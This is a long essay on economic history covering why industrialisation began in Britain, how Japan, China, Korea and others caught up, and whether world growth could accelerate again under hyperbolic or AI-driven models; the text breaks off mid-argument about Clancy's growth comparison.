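Kremer's assumption that everyone has the same chance of inventing something works badly over a few centuries. In 1700, China had 138 million people and Great Britain had 6.2 million. If everyone had been equally likely to start an industrial revolution, China would have started one before Britain about 96% of the time. Britain's success is good evidence that people's chances differed greatly between countries, though it may not be much evidence of whether Britain had better prospects than France.

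China's later history also supports this. Its population nearly tripled between 1690 and 1840, yet Broadberry and Zhai find that productivity fell. Ideas also have to survive and spread before others can use them. Abraham Darby had to discover coke smelting for himself about seven centuries after Chinese ironmasters began using it widely.

Kremer accepts that institutions may matter more than population size over short periods. He also considers whether poor people might invent less. If so, a larger population has more potential inventors, but each has less land and a lower income, and is therefore less likely to invent. He calculates that if land's share of output is one-third, the effect of lower incomes outweighs the effect of having more people only when each person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income.

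This threshold depends on how much crowding lowers income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 1% larger population lowered English wages by about 0.7%. At that rate, population growth would reduce the number of inventions if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than income to the power of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Crowding could therefore have reduced invention more easily than Kremer's figure suggests.

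The Malthusian assumption has better support. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares countries between the years 1 and 1500 and finds that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

### How long the world might have waited

The two approaches give very different answers for a world without Britain. Britain had about 1% of the world's people in 1780. If everyone was equally likely to invent something, losing Britain would have slowed progress by about 1%, delaying a breakthrough due in two centuries by about two years. In the example with France, losing Britain removes three-fifths of the yearly chance of a breakthrough. France alone would have a 33% chance of one within two centuries, and would need almost 350 years to reach 50%.

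Belgium, the Netherlands, the German states and North America were also candidates. If together they added a further 0.3% chance each year to France's, the chance of a breakthrough somewhere would be 63% within two centuries and 92% within five. These rates are guesses, but they seem reasonable. Without Britain, Europe would still have had its experimental science, French inventors working on spinning machines, Belgian coal and competition between states. But it would have lost many of its best mechanics and the country where machines were most profitable.

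It is therefore more likely than not that some part of Europe or North America would have industrialised by about 1950, though probably later than Britain did. A delay of several decades would not be surprising, and two centuries is quite possible.

Without Britain or European science, an industrial revolution could have taken far longer to arrive. Goldstone lists seven earlier golden ages, from Athens in the fifth century BC to Holland, all of which faded. The first cotton mills came about 2,200 years after Athens's golden age. If later societies had been no better placed than Athens, another wait of similar length would be a fair guess. They were almost certainly better placed, because they had more people and could draw on more knowledge, including printing. But China went five centuries after the Song without significant productivity growth, so a larger population and a long technical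 tradition did not guarantee progress. An industrial revolution within another thousand years seems plausible, but there is too little evidence to give a useful probability.

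## How other countries industrialised, and why many did not

Once Britain had spinning machines and steam engines, other countries could buy them and hire British mechanics, and many did so quickly. Britain's first modern spinning mill opened in 1771. France had one by 1778, the United States by 1791 and Russia by 1793, and in 1817 a British firm shipped a complete steam-powered mill to Calcutta. Yet in 1911 Britain still had 40% of the world's factory cotton spindles and accounted for 81% of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth, even though its workers earned far more than workers in most competing countries.

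### The same machines with more workers

In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, Clark (1987) asks why low wages did not let poorer countries take over the cotton trade. Around 1910, labour made up about 62% of the cost of turning raw cotton into cloth in Britain. An English mill worker earned $5 a week and a Chinese one 54 cents, and Chinese mills ran their machines for nearly twice as many hours a year. Clark calculates that if Chinese workers had each looked after as many machines as English workers did, a Chinese mill selling at English prices would have earned 33% a year on its capital, compared with the 8% he assumes for English mills. At those rates, a million dollars invested in Shanghai would have grown to about $295 million in twenty years, compared with less than $5 million in Lancashire.

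Nothing like this happened, because mills in poor countries employed many more people per machine. Clark measures this in "loom-equivalents" per worker, adding looms and spindles together after weighting each by the labour it needed in Britain. The last column of the table shows how fast each industry's stock of machinery grew between about 1890 and 1910.

| Place | Weekly wage | Loom-equivalents per worker | Growth of industry, % a year |
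|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | 1.6 |
| Southern United States | $6.50 | 2.65 | 9.4 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | 0.9 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | 3.1 |
| France | $3.70 | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | 9.6 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | 5.1 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | 10.0 |

Wages differed by a factor of 16 between New England and China, but the cost of labour per machine differed by a factor of less than 3. Clark estimates that, after allowing for this and for longer hours, only Japan, India and China should have been able to undersell Britain abroad. They were also the only poor countries that competed in foreign markets.

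He then tries to explain the extra workers. The machines were not the cause, since most came from the same Lancashire makers. Chinese machines produced less per hour than English ones in 1910, so the mills were not using cheap labour to get more out of each machine. Even if the machines had produced 15% more, that would have justified only about a seventh of the extra workers. Poor cotton, which breaks more often and so needs more attention, does not account for the overstaffing, because mills were just as overstaffed in jobs unrelated to breakages, such as removing full spools. Inexperience also explains little. The mills of the southern United States grew about as fast as China's and hired farmers who had never seen a factory, yet each worker there tended more than five times as much machinery as a Chinese worker.

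The workers' own ability was not the problem either. The cotton mills of the northern United States were the most productive in the world, and 28% of their workforce came from Poland, Portugal, Greece and Italy. Mills in those countries needed three to six times as many workers per machine. Clark concludes that the local environment limited how much work people did, and he attributes this to culture.

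This conclusion is weaker than the evidence leading up to it, because Clark reaches it by elimination, and any cause he overlooked would look like culture. Some workers in Bombay told a visitor that they refused to mind more machines because many men could not find work and it would be unfair to take their places, which could be a reasonable response to unemployment. Clark replies that disputes over staffing occurred in rich countries too, at levels that matched local wages, but that pattern could arise whether low effort caused low wages or low wages caused low effort.

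Whatever the cause, buying equipment was not enough to make workers as productive as British ones. Japan became an industrial country despite this gap in productivity. In 1910, its spindles and looms produced 96–98% as much per hour as English ones, but its mills needed almost four times as many workers to run them.

### Technical books in Japan

*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) argues that Japan succeeded because its government made Western technical knowledge available in Japanese. Japan opened to trade in 1858 and began its Meiji reforms in 1868, but in 1883 primary products still made up about 80% of its exports. By 1896, the share of manufactures had tripled to about 60%. No other region in the study had as large a rise in this share between 1880 and 1910.

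Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages to find out what people could read. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese readers were not much better off than Arabic readers. Translators could do little to help at first because Japanese had no words for things such as railways and telegraphs. If translators had each invented their own words, readers would have had to learn several names for the same machine part.

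The government began to deal with this after American warships arrived in 1853. It set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. A much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. Translators made new words from Chinese characters that educated people already knew. The word for telegraph, for example, is *denshin*, which combines the characters for "electric" and "message". The number of new words entering Japanese rose from about 100 a year before the 1860s to more than 1,000 a year after the second dictionary.

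The state also paid for translations. Private publishers had little reason to, because rivals could paraphrase a translated manual and sell it for less. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the people they could identify as translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. The national library held 706 technical books in Japanese in 1880 and 2,823 in 1890. By then, only English and French had more technical books.

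The founder of Japan's first cotton mill, Ishikawa Masatatsu, had no such help. He worked from an English book on spinning, but he could not read English, so someone spent a year translating it into Dutch, which he could read. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord had hired him as an adviser.

### Which industries gained from the books

If written knowledge mattered, Japanese exports should have grown fastest in industries that had the most to learn from British inventions. Juhász and colleagues measure this by comparing the wording of 460 English-language books about particular industries with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turn each text into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase, with less weight on expressions that appear everywhere. The similarity of the two lists is

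patent relevance = (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …) ÷ (√(p₁² + p₂² + …) × √(m₁² + m₂² + …))

Here p₁ is the weight of the first word in the patents and m₁ is its weight in the industry's manuals. If the patents have a weight of 3 for "spindle" and 4 for "steam", and a manual has 4 and 3, the relevance is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A manual that shared no words with the patents would score 0. Real scores are much lower than 0.96 because the texts contain so many different words. Textile yarn has the highest, at 0.146, and lead has one of the lowest, at 0.007.

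They then estimate

export growth = region effect + b × patent relevance

for up to 93 industries in 37 regions between the early 1880s and 1905–10. The table gives b as the extra export growth of an industry whose patent relevance was one standard deviation higher.

| Region | Extra export growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Japan | 12.1 |
| All other regions | −3.0 |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | 0.8 |
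| Regions speaking other languages, except Japan | −7.0 |

The third row is the sum of two estimates in the paper, −7.0 for regions outside Japan and an additional 7.8 for those speaking one of the four languages. The additional effect is statistically clear, so these regions did much better in the relevant industries than regions without technical books. But the total effect for them is close to zero, far below Japan's. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it had more to learn.

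The timing also fits. Between 1875 and 1880, Japanese exports grew more slowly in industries with high patent relevance, as they did in other poor countries. The relationship turned positive around 1890, just after the number of books rose sharply. If a change in trade policy or government were the cause, the effect would probably have appeared sooner, since Japan had by then been open to trade for more than thirty years.

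The size of the effect is much less certain. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Juhász and colleagues measure export growth from 1875 instead of the early 1880s and find effects of only 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points a year for periods ending between 1895 and 1910. These estimates cover 45 to 47 industries, while the figure of 12.1 covers 71. The paper's estimate for productivity is 1.2 points a year.

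Books were also only one part of what the government did. Compulsory schooling began in 1872, and the share of boys in elementary school rose from 40% in 1874 to 91% in 1890. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, and sent students and officials abroad. Cotton mills that employed a university-trained engineer were more productive than those that did not. The first children to go through the new schools reached working age in the 1880s, when the books appeared, so it is hard to separate the effect of the books from that of having more people who could understand them.

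### Necessary but not sufficient

Juhász and colleagues argue that cheap access to written technical knowledge was necessary for industrialisation in this period, because only regions that had it moved towards the industries that British inventions had transformed. They cite China after 1949 as evidence that such access was not sufficient. The Communist government published translations of Russian textbooks on a large scale, and the number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. Yet Chinese income per person in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies, especially the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution.

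The argument that codification was not enough is convincing, because one country that had the books and stayed poor is enough to prove it. It is harder to show that codification was necessary. India had a large cotton industry, British machines and many British managers, but in 1891 only 386,032 Indians, or 0.14% of the population, could read English, and there were almost no technical books in Indian languages. By the paper's estimate, more than forty Japanese could read a technical manual for every Indian who could. The lack of readable manuals may have held India back, but so may colonial rule. Many of the other regions without books also had weak or foreign governments. China's government, for instance, raised about an eighth as much tax per person as Japan's in 1884, so it could not have paid for schools like Japan's.

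Codified knowledge also does not explain the differences Clark found. German and French mill owners had plenty of technical books in their own languages, but needed far more workers per machine than English mill owners did. Japanese mills needed about as many as Indian mills. Books may have helped Japanese firms set up modern industries, while low wages let them sell abroad even though each worker tended few machines.

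### Soviet machines with and without training

Buying machinery does not provide the tacit knowledge needed to run it well. To measure how much that knowledge matters, a researcher would ideally give some factories only machines, give others machines and training, and follow both for decades. A quarrel between two Communist governments produced conditions close to this experiment.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a set of large industrial works known as the 156 Projects, at a cost equal to 46% of China's GDP in 1949. Twenty of them were steel complexes, containing 304 plants in total. Each plant was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and Soviet experts, who would spend about three years teaching Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians. But deliveries ran late, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly stopped them and called its experts home. By then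 98 plants had received machines and training, and 91 had received only machines. The other 115 had received neither and kept using older Chinese equipment.

Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, follow these plants for four decades. Accidents seem to have determined much of what each plant received. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each meant to get a copy of the same Soviet blast furnace plant, but a fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace before it left the Soviet Union. The experts reached China late because their translators had not learned Chinese in time. They trained workers at Baotou but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. A visitor in the early 1960s found that Baotou made high-quality steel, while Tangshan had the same modern equipment but produced a lot of faulty output.

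Simplified, their equation is

log output = plant effect + year effect + β × machinery + γ × training

They estimate β and γ separately for each year after the transfer. β compares plants that received machines with plants that received nothing, and γ is the further gain from training. Plants that received only machines produced no more than plants that received nothing for the first two years, but 12.0% more after seven years. This advantage then faded and was no longer statistically significant after twenty years. Plants that also received training produced 7.9% more than plants with only machines after two years, 19.1% more after twenty and 48.7% more after forty.

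The effects of training lasted because trained plants kept changing. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, these plants developed new ways of making steel and replaced Soviet equipment as it became obsolete. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to do this than plants that had received nothing. Firms that supplied the trained plants or bought from them also became more productive, but firms linked to the other plants did not.

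The three groups had similar output, workers and locations beforehand, and their output had followed similar trends, which makes the comparison unusually good. But no plant received training without machines, so the effect of training alone is unknown. The engineers also took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, so the training passed on codified as well as tacit knowledge. Because the study compares plants with one another, it does not measure the programme's effect on China as a whole. National policies kept the country poor even though some steelworks were well run.

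The result helps to explain why foreign experts sometimes have so little lasting effect. In 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 cotton mill managers were British. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited a Soviet-aided steelworks in China in the 1950s, he was struck that Chinese experts ran the whole process, whereas British and American firms had kept Indians out of the most important jobs. A plant run by a foreign expert may stay productive long after he leaves if he trains his replacement.

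### Protection and industrial policy

People learn some of these skills only by producing things. This is the basis of the infant-industry argument that a government should shield a new industry from foreign competition until it has had time to learn. Suppose a new mill makes yarn for 12 shillings when British yarn costs 10, and its costs fall by 3% a year as it gains experience. It catches up in six years if British costs stand still. If British costs fall by 2% a year, it needs about eighteen years, and customers pay more for their yarn until then.

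Governments rarely choose at random which industries to protect, so the argument is hard to test. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) tests it using Napoleon's attempt to shut British goods out of Europe during the wars of 1803–15. Smugglers could still bring goods in by some routes, so the blockade protected some parts of the French Empire much better than others, for reasons unrelated to their cotton industries. Mechanised spinning expanded more in the better-protected regions.

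These regions still had more mechanised spinning long after the wars, and Juhász's 2015 version of the paper finds that their spinning firms also had higher labour productivity. French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after the peace, according to an abstract in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, so French producers could now sell to customers who were free to buy elsewhere. Juhász (2014) reports that France and Belgium still had larger spinning industries in 1850 than Continental countries that the blockade had not protected. Across industry as a whole, the better-protected regions had higher output per person (measured as value added), but only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

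This is good evidence that temporary protection can establish an industry, but it doesn't show that France as a whole was better off, because the comparison between regions leaves out the higher prices and lost trade that the blockade caused across the country. Other countries had less success with tariffs. Russia built a big cotton industry behind high tariffs, but the industry sold mainly at home. India had a tariff in the 1930s and still became the largest market for Japanese cloth. Japan industrialised without protective tariffs, which treaties with Western powers prohibited until after 1910. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász warned that the infant-industry argument applies only to countries behind the technological frontier. It doesn't apply to American steelmakers, for example, who have already had time to learn how to make steel.

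South Korea is the best-known modern case. From 1973 to 1979, Park Chung Hee's government directed cheap credit and tax relief to heavy industries such as steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and machinery. The economist Nathan Lane compares these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the policy. He finds that they grew faster and became stronger exporters, and that industries that bought their products gained too. He also finds that the benefits continued after Park's assassination in 1979 ended the policy.

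The lasting gains are the most persuasive evidence, since an industry that depends on subsidies should shrink when they stop. But the government may have chosen industries that would have done well anyway, and cheap credit for some firms left less credit for others.

Korea also invested heavily in knowledge. Park admired Meiji Japan, and his government founded a research institute to help companies find and adopt foreign techniques, with a budget larger than all university spending on science and engineering. Government institutes employed 2,135 researchers in 1965 and 5,628 in 1970. Subsidised steelmakers therefore had more help learning new techniques than most protected industries in other countries, and Lane's results may not apply to a country that offers only subsidies.

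Exports also mattered because a modern factory has large fixed costs and so needs many customers. *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) argues that where trade is costly, a poor country can industrialise profitably only if its home market is big enough. Korea was small and poor in the 1960s, and its firms found their customers abroad.

### Whether China repeated Britain's stages

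The economist Yi Wen argues that China succeeded after 1978 because it went through the same stages as Britain, in the same order. First, small rural workshops made simple goods for wider markets, as English cottage spinners had. Large factories then mass-produced textiles and other light goods. China moved into heavy industry on a large scale only after this had created enough demand for machines, energy and transport. In his view, earlier Chinese governments failed because they tried to start with heavy industry, before there was a market for it.

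Mao's government spent 45% of the investment in the 156 Projects on steel, but this produced little growth. Japan developed its cotton industry before its machinery industry, and technicians from the spinning mills helped develop Toyoda's power loom in 1909. Japanese firms could not have made precise machines earlier because they lacked suppliers of good bolts, castings and standard parts.

But the order in which China's industries developed does not prove that this order caused its growth. After 1978 the government also let farmers and firms sell at market prices, opened the country to trade and ended the campaigns that had disrupted it. Any of these changes could have raised growth whichever industry came first. The steel plants are also evidence against a strict version of Wen's theory. They were built at the wrong stage according to the theory, yet those with trained staff kept improving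 for forty years and exported high-quality steel once China opened up. Without them, later manufacturers would have started with less steel and fewer engineers. South Korea began its drive into heavy industry little more than a decade after its rapid growth started, much sooner than Britain had. Some skills have to come before others, but a country that can import machines and teachers need not acquire those skills in the same order as Britain or at the same pace.

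The factory stage may also be getting shorter. The development economist Dani Rodrik finds that industry's share of employment now peaks at a lower level, and at a much lower income per person, than it did in the countries that industrialised early. He calls this premature deindustrialisation. It has been severe in Latin America, while several Asian exporters have largely escaped it.

Part of the reason is that factories now need fewer workers. If demand for a country's manufactures grows by 4% a year and output per worker grows by 5%, factory employment falls by about 1% a year even though output is rising. Competition from established exporters such as China also reduces factory employment by lowering demand for the country's goods. In the past, industrialisation raised incomes partly by giving farm workers more productive jobs, and fewer workers can make that move when there are fewer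 factory jobs. Poor countries may grow in other ways, such as by selling services abroad, but far fewer countries have become rich that way.

### Why followers can grow at 8 to 10% a year

Japan after the Second World War, South Korea from the 1960s and China after 1978 all had long periods in which total output grew by 8 to 10% a year. The United States has never grown so fast for so long in peacetime. These countries could grow this fast because they started far behind.

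Some of the growth came from workers moving from farms to factories. Suppose that 80% of workers farm, 20% work in factories, and a factory worker produces four times as much as a farmer. If 2% of the workforce moves from farms to factories each year, output per worker rises by 3.75% in the first year, although nobody has become better at either job. After forty years, no farmers are left to move, and this source of growth ends with output per worker at two and a half times its original level.

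A follower can also save much of its income and invest it in equipment that others have already tested. When workers have few machines, each new one adds a lot to output, and imported techniques make each machine more productive than the last. These gains shrink as the country approaches the frontier. If its income per person starts at a tenth of the frontier's and grows by 8% a year while the frontier grows by 2%, it catches up in about forty years. To keep growing at 8% after that, it would have to develop new techniques faster than any leading economy ever has.

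Late starters can grow faster than early ones because they have more to copy. Japan's income per person grew by only 1.4% a year between 1885 and 1900, while its exports were transformed. A country that started in 1960 could adopt everything Japan had adopted by 1900, as well as electric motors, modern steelmaking and container ships.

Clark's cotton mills are a small example of this. Between about 1890 and 1910, the stock of cotton machinery grew by roughly 10% a year in China and Japan, but by only 0.9% in Lancashire, which had built many of the machines. China's growth rate measures how quickly it added machinery, not how quickly spinning technology was advancing.

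The same mistake is easier to make with figures for the whole world. Suppose the leading economies produce 60% of world output and grow by 2% a year. If growth in the rest of the world rises from 2% to 8%, world growth rises from 2% to 4.4%, even though the leading economies are growing no faster. World growth then slows again as the other countries catch up. Fast growth in Korea or China is therefore evidence of successful catch-up industrialisation, but not of a second acceleration.

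Catch-up could still raise frontier growth indirectly. Countries that become rich train scientists and engineers, who may then make discoveries that the leading economies can use. So far this has not been enough. Japan and South Korea have added many researchers to the world's total, but American income per person has continued to grow at about 2% a year.

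## Whether the growth rate can jump again: the long-run series

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and no later invention has changed that rate for long. On this record, a second acceleration looks unlikely. People who expect one usually point to the longer record of total world output since the end of the last Ice Age. That output once took many centuries to double, but it doubled in 19 years between 2000 and 2019. Someone in 1700 who ruled out such growth because it had never happened before would have been wrong.

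In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that growth has been by far the fastest in the last two hundred years. People disagree about how growth reached that rate. The world may have passed through a few separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate; growth may have sped up all along as the world economy became larger; or it may have changed only once, around the Industrial Revolution. These three readings lead to very different forecasts.

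### Separate growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson divided history into eras of exponential growth, in which output always takes the same time to double. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. The figures below come from his revision of May 2000. To join an old way of producing things to a new one, he used the formula

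output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is what the old mode would produce and y is what the new one would. If a is 1, the two add up. The change is more abrupt when a is higher and very gradual when a is close to 0.

| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output it added | a for the change into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
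| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Farming economies grew about 246 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies about 144 times as fast as farming ones. Hanson added a third ratio from biology: the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, so hunting economies grew about 152 times as fast as brains had. If growth speeds up again by one of these ratios, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would become 67 million times as large in a year. In 2000, Hanson thought such a speedup might come within a century.

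The forecast depends heavily on the formula. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials, which fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. With that formula, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to 4 years. The date of the next jump is also uncertain. If the industrial era added as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson revised the paper. The sum of four exponentials gives 1963, 2032 or 2066.

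Later growth has also been slower than the model implied. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year. In 2020, when the model gives the old and new modes equal weight, growth should have been about halfway between their rates, or roughly 5.7%. But world output grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

Hanson's account of how one era replaces another is more useful than his dates. Suppose 1% of the economy grows by 10% a year and the rest by 1%. Total growth is 1.09%, and the fast part is easy to overlook. After fifty years it makes up 42% of the economy, and total growth is 4.8%, although neither part has sped up. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. So a new era might first appear as a small sector with an unusually high growth rate. But most such sectors slow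 down before they transform the economy, as Hanson says.

### Hyperbolic growth

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as output rises. In the simplest case the two rise in proportion:

growth rate = g × output ÷ starting output

Here g is the growth rate at the start. Solving the equation gives

output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − g × t)

If g is 3%, the term in brackets reaches zero after 1 ÷ 0.03, or 33 years, and output becomes infinite.

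| Years from the start | Output, start = 1 | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 30% |
| 33 | 100 | 300% |

At a steady 3%, output after 33 years would be only 2.7 times its original level. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and the infinite series adds up to 33.3 years.

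In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and projected that the population would become infinite in November 2026. The curve had matched past data well, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied the idea to world output, which he thought a better measure of the capacity to innovate. In his data, output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices. A smooth hyperbolic curve fits these figures remarkably well and reaches infinity in 2047. From the values he gives along the curve, its growth rate is roughly

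growth rate = 1.8 ÷ years left until 2047

This gives growth of 0.09% a year in AD 1, 0.3% in 1450, 0.9% in 1850 and 6% in 2019. On this curve, the growth rate rises by about half each time output doubles.

To account for plagues, wars and lucky discoveries, Roodman also built a version of his model in which chance pushes output up or down. He simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BC, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In a smaller set of twenty, one reached infinite output by 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. When he started the simulations from 2019, the median year of infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

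In Roodman's model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. That is too confident for a claim about the world economy, because the calculation allows for bad luck and imprecise estimates but assumes that the equation itself is right.

Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and then predicting output at that date. When the equation is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Actual output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile. If the equation were right, the chance of output exceeding the 90th percentile at three given dates would be one in a thousand. At all four dates tested since 1990, actual output is unusually low compared with the predictions.

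Growth therefore rose more in the nineteenth century than a steady acceleration predicts, and it has risen less since. That pattern looks more like a break followed by fairly constant growth. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution appears almost exactly on trend in a crude plot of output against doubling time. But the plot uses logarithmic scales and covers a 46,000-fold rise in output, so growth at twice the expected rate is hard to see. Roodman's test is more sensitive, and he accepts that his model cannot fully explain the Industrial Revolution.

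### What stops output from becoming infinite

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate before that point, because something it leaves out becomes important. For example, new techniques take time to spread, but his equations let every improvement take effect everywhere at once. In another simulation, he included natural resources that production uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. Limits like these rule out infinite output but could still allow a period of extremely fast growth.

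He also shows why ordinary economic theory can produce an explosion. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds 4 units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6 and output to 36. In the next round, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

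Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy produces, which builds in steady growth. Roodman finds the fixed rate implausible because richer societies spend more on research.

How strongly output affects growth makes an enormous difference. Suppose that

growth rate = 3% × (output ÷ starting output)^B

If B is above 0, output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.03 × B) years.

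| B | Growth when output is 10 times as large | Years until infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33 |
| 0.56 | 11% | 60 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 333 |
| 0 | 3% | Never |
| −0.1 | 2.4% | Never |

Roodman's smooth curve corresponds to a B of about 0.56. With that value and 3% growth in 2019, output would become infinite around 2080, three decades after his date of 2047. His date is earlier because growth in his model returns quickly to the long-run curve. FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a related criticism of AI growth models in which machines replace all labour. In these models, the explosion eventually dies out if returns to machines and other capital diminish even slightly, but output goes to infinity if they increase slightly. Nobody can measure returns precisely enough to be sure which case applies.

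The fall in birth rates best explains why growth stopped accelerating. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced a larger population.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses growth in the number of researchers to explain both the acceleration of the last 10,000 years and the constant frontier growth of the last 150 years. In the most plausible models, new ideas become harder to find, so even steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. The growth rate rises only if higher output makes that number grow faster.

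This weakens the simple argument that growth will speed up because it did so before. If population growth drove the acceleration, its cause has largely disappeared. Growth could accelerate again if something else turned extra output into more research. That is why people who use the long-run record to forecast explosive growth usually assume AI will do this in place of a growing population.

### Garfinkel and the early data

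All of this assumes that growth rose gradually before the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found almost no evidence that it did. Growth certainly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single change of growth regime explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He concluded that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people had supposed, though he did not fit a new growth equation or give a date for the next jump.

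His main objection is that much of the early data is guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates are widely used, defended their early figures but joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Early output figures are no more reliable, because they depend on the same population estimates. Roodman got his first figure by multiplying 4 million people by $400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of subsistence income. Hanson's data come from the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred early income from the rate of population growth. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, updated in July 2026, still relies on Maddison's figures for the years before 1820.

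Small errors in the population estimates can reverse the trend. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 400 million in 1500. Population growth then rises from 0.039% a year in the first period to 0.046% in the second. If there were really 300 million people in AD 1, growth falls from 0.043% to 0.019%. An error of a factor of 1.5 is quite possible for AD 1.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before. He found that the best-grounded series are, if anything, slightly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth. When he estimated one parameter of Kremer's model from more recent data, the model sometimes no longer predicted hyperbolic growth. He came to suspect, after some reading on the history of agriculture, that the model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

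In a reply under Garfinkel's post, one commenter agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that removing them also removes some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than the hyperbolic model predicts. The remaining figures show very slow growth in prehistory, faster growth by 1500, and a clear rise over the next several centuries, for which the data are better. A model with separate eras also needs more parameters than a continuous curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The commenter distrusted the archaeological series too, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind.

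He was right that a gradual rise after 1500 is hard to reconcile with a theory of sudden jumps. It is easier to reconcile with Garfinkel's account, which spreads the change over several centuries. English evidence favours Garfinkel. Productivity in England most likely began to grow around 1600 and grew faster after 1810. Broadberry and Zhai describe north-western Europe's rising income after 1700 as continuing a process that began in the fourteenth century. In China, which had far more people, productivity did not grow at all in these centuries. This looks much more like a slow change that began in one region and then spread than like a whole world accelerating as its population grew. But evidence from a few countries cannot settle what happened to world output before 1500, and Garfinkel himself says we are largely ignorant about it.

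### How large a comparable jump would be

The argument can also be made from the British figures. On the dates Clancy uses, the growth rate of income per person rose about fifteenfold. The same increase from today's 2% would bring it to 30%, so explosive growth may seem to have a precedent.

Clancy himself rejects this comparison, because growth in an ordinary good year could then reach ten times the long-run average. The equivalent today would be a year of around 20% growth. Someone in 1700 who heard about growth of 1% a year would have lived through individual years that were better than that, but would not have seen such growth continue for generations.

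He therefore measures the change in standard deviations of yearly growth, which describe how far growth in a typical year is from its average. In simplified form,

equivalent growth today = current growth + 0.95 × (variation now ÷ variation then)

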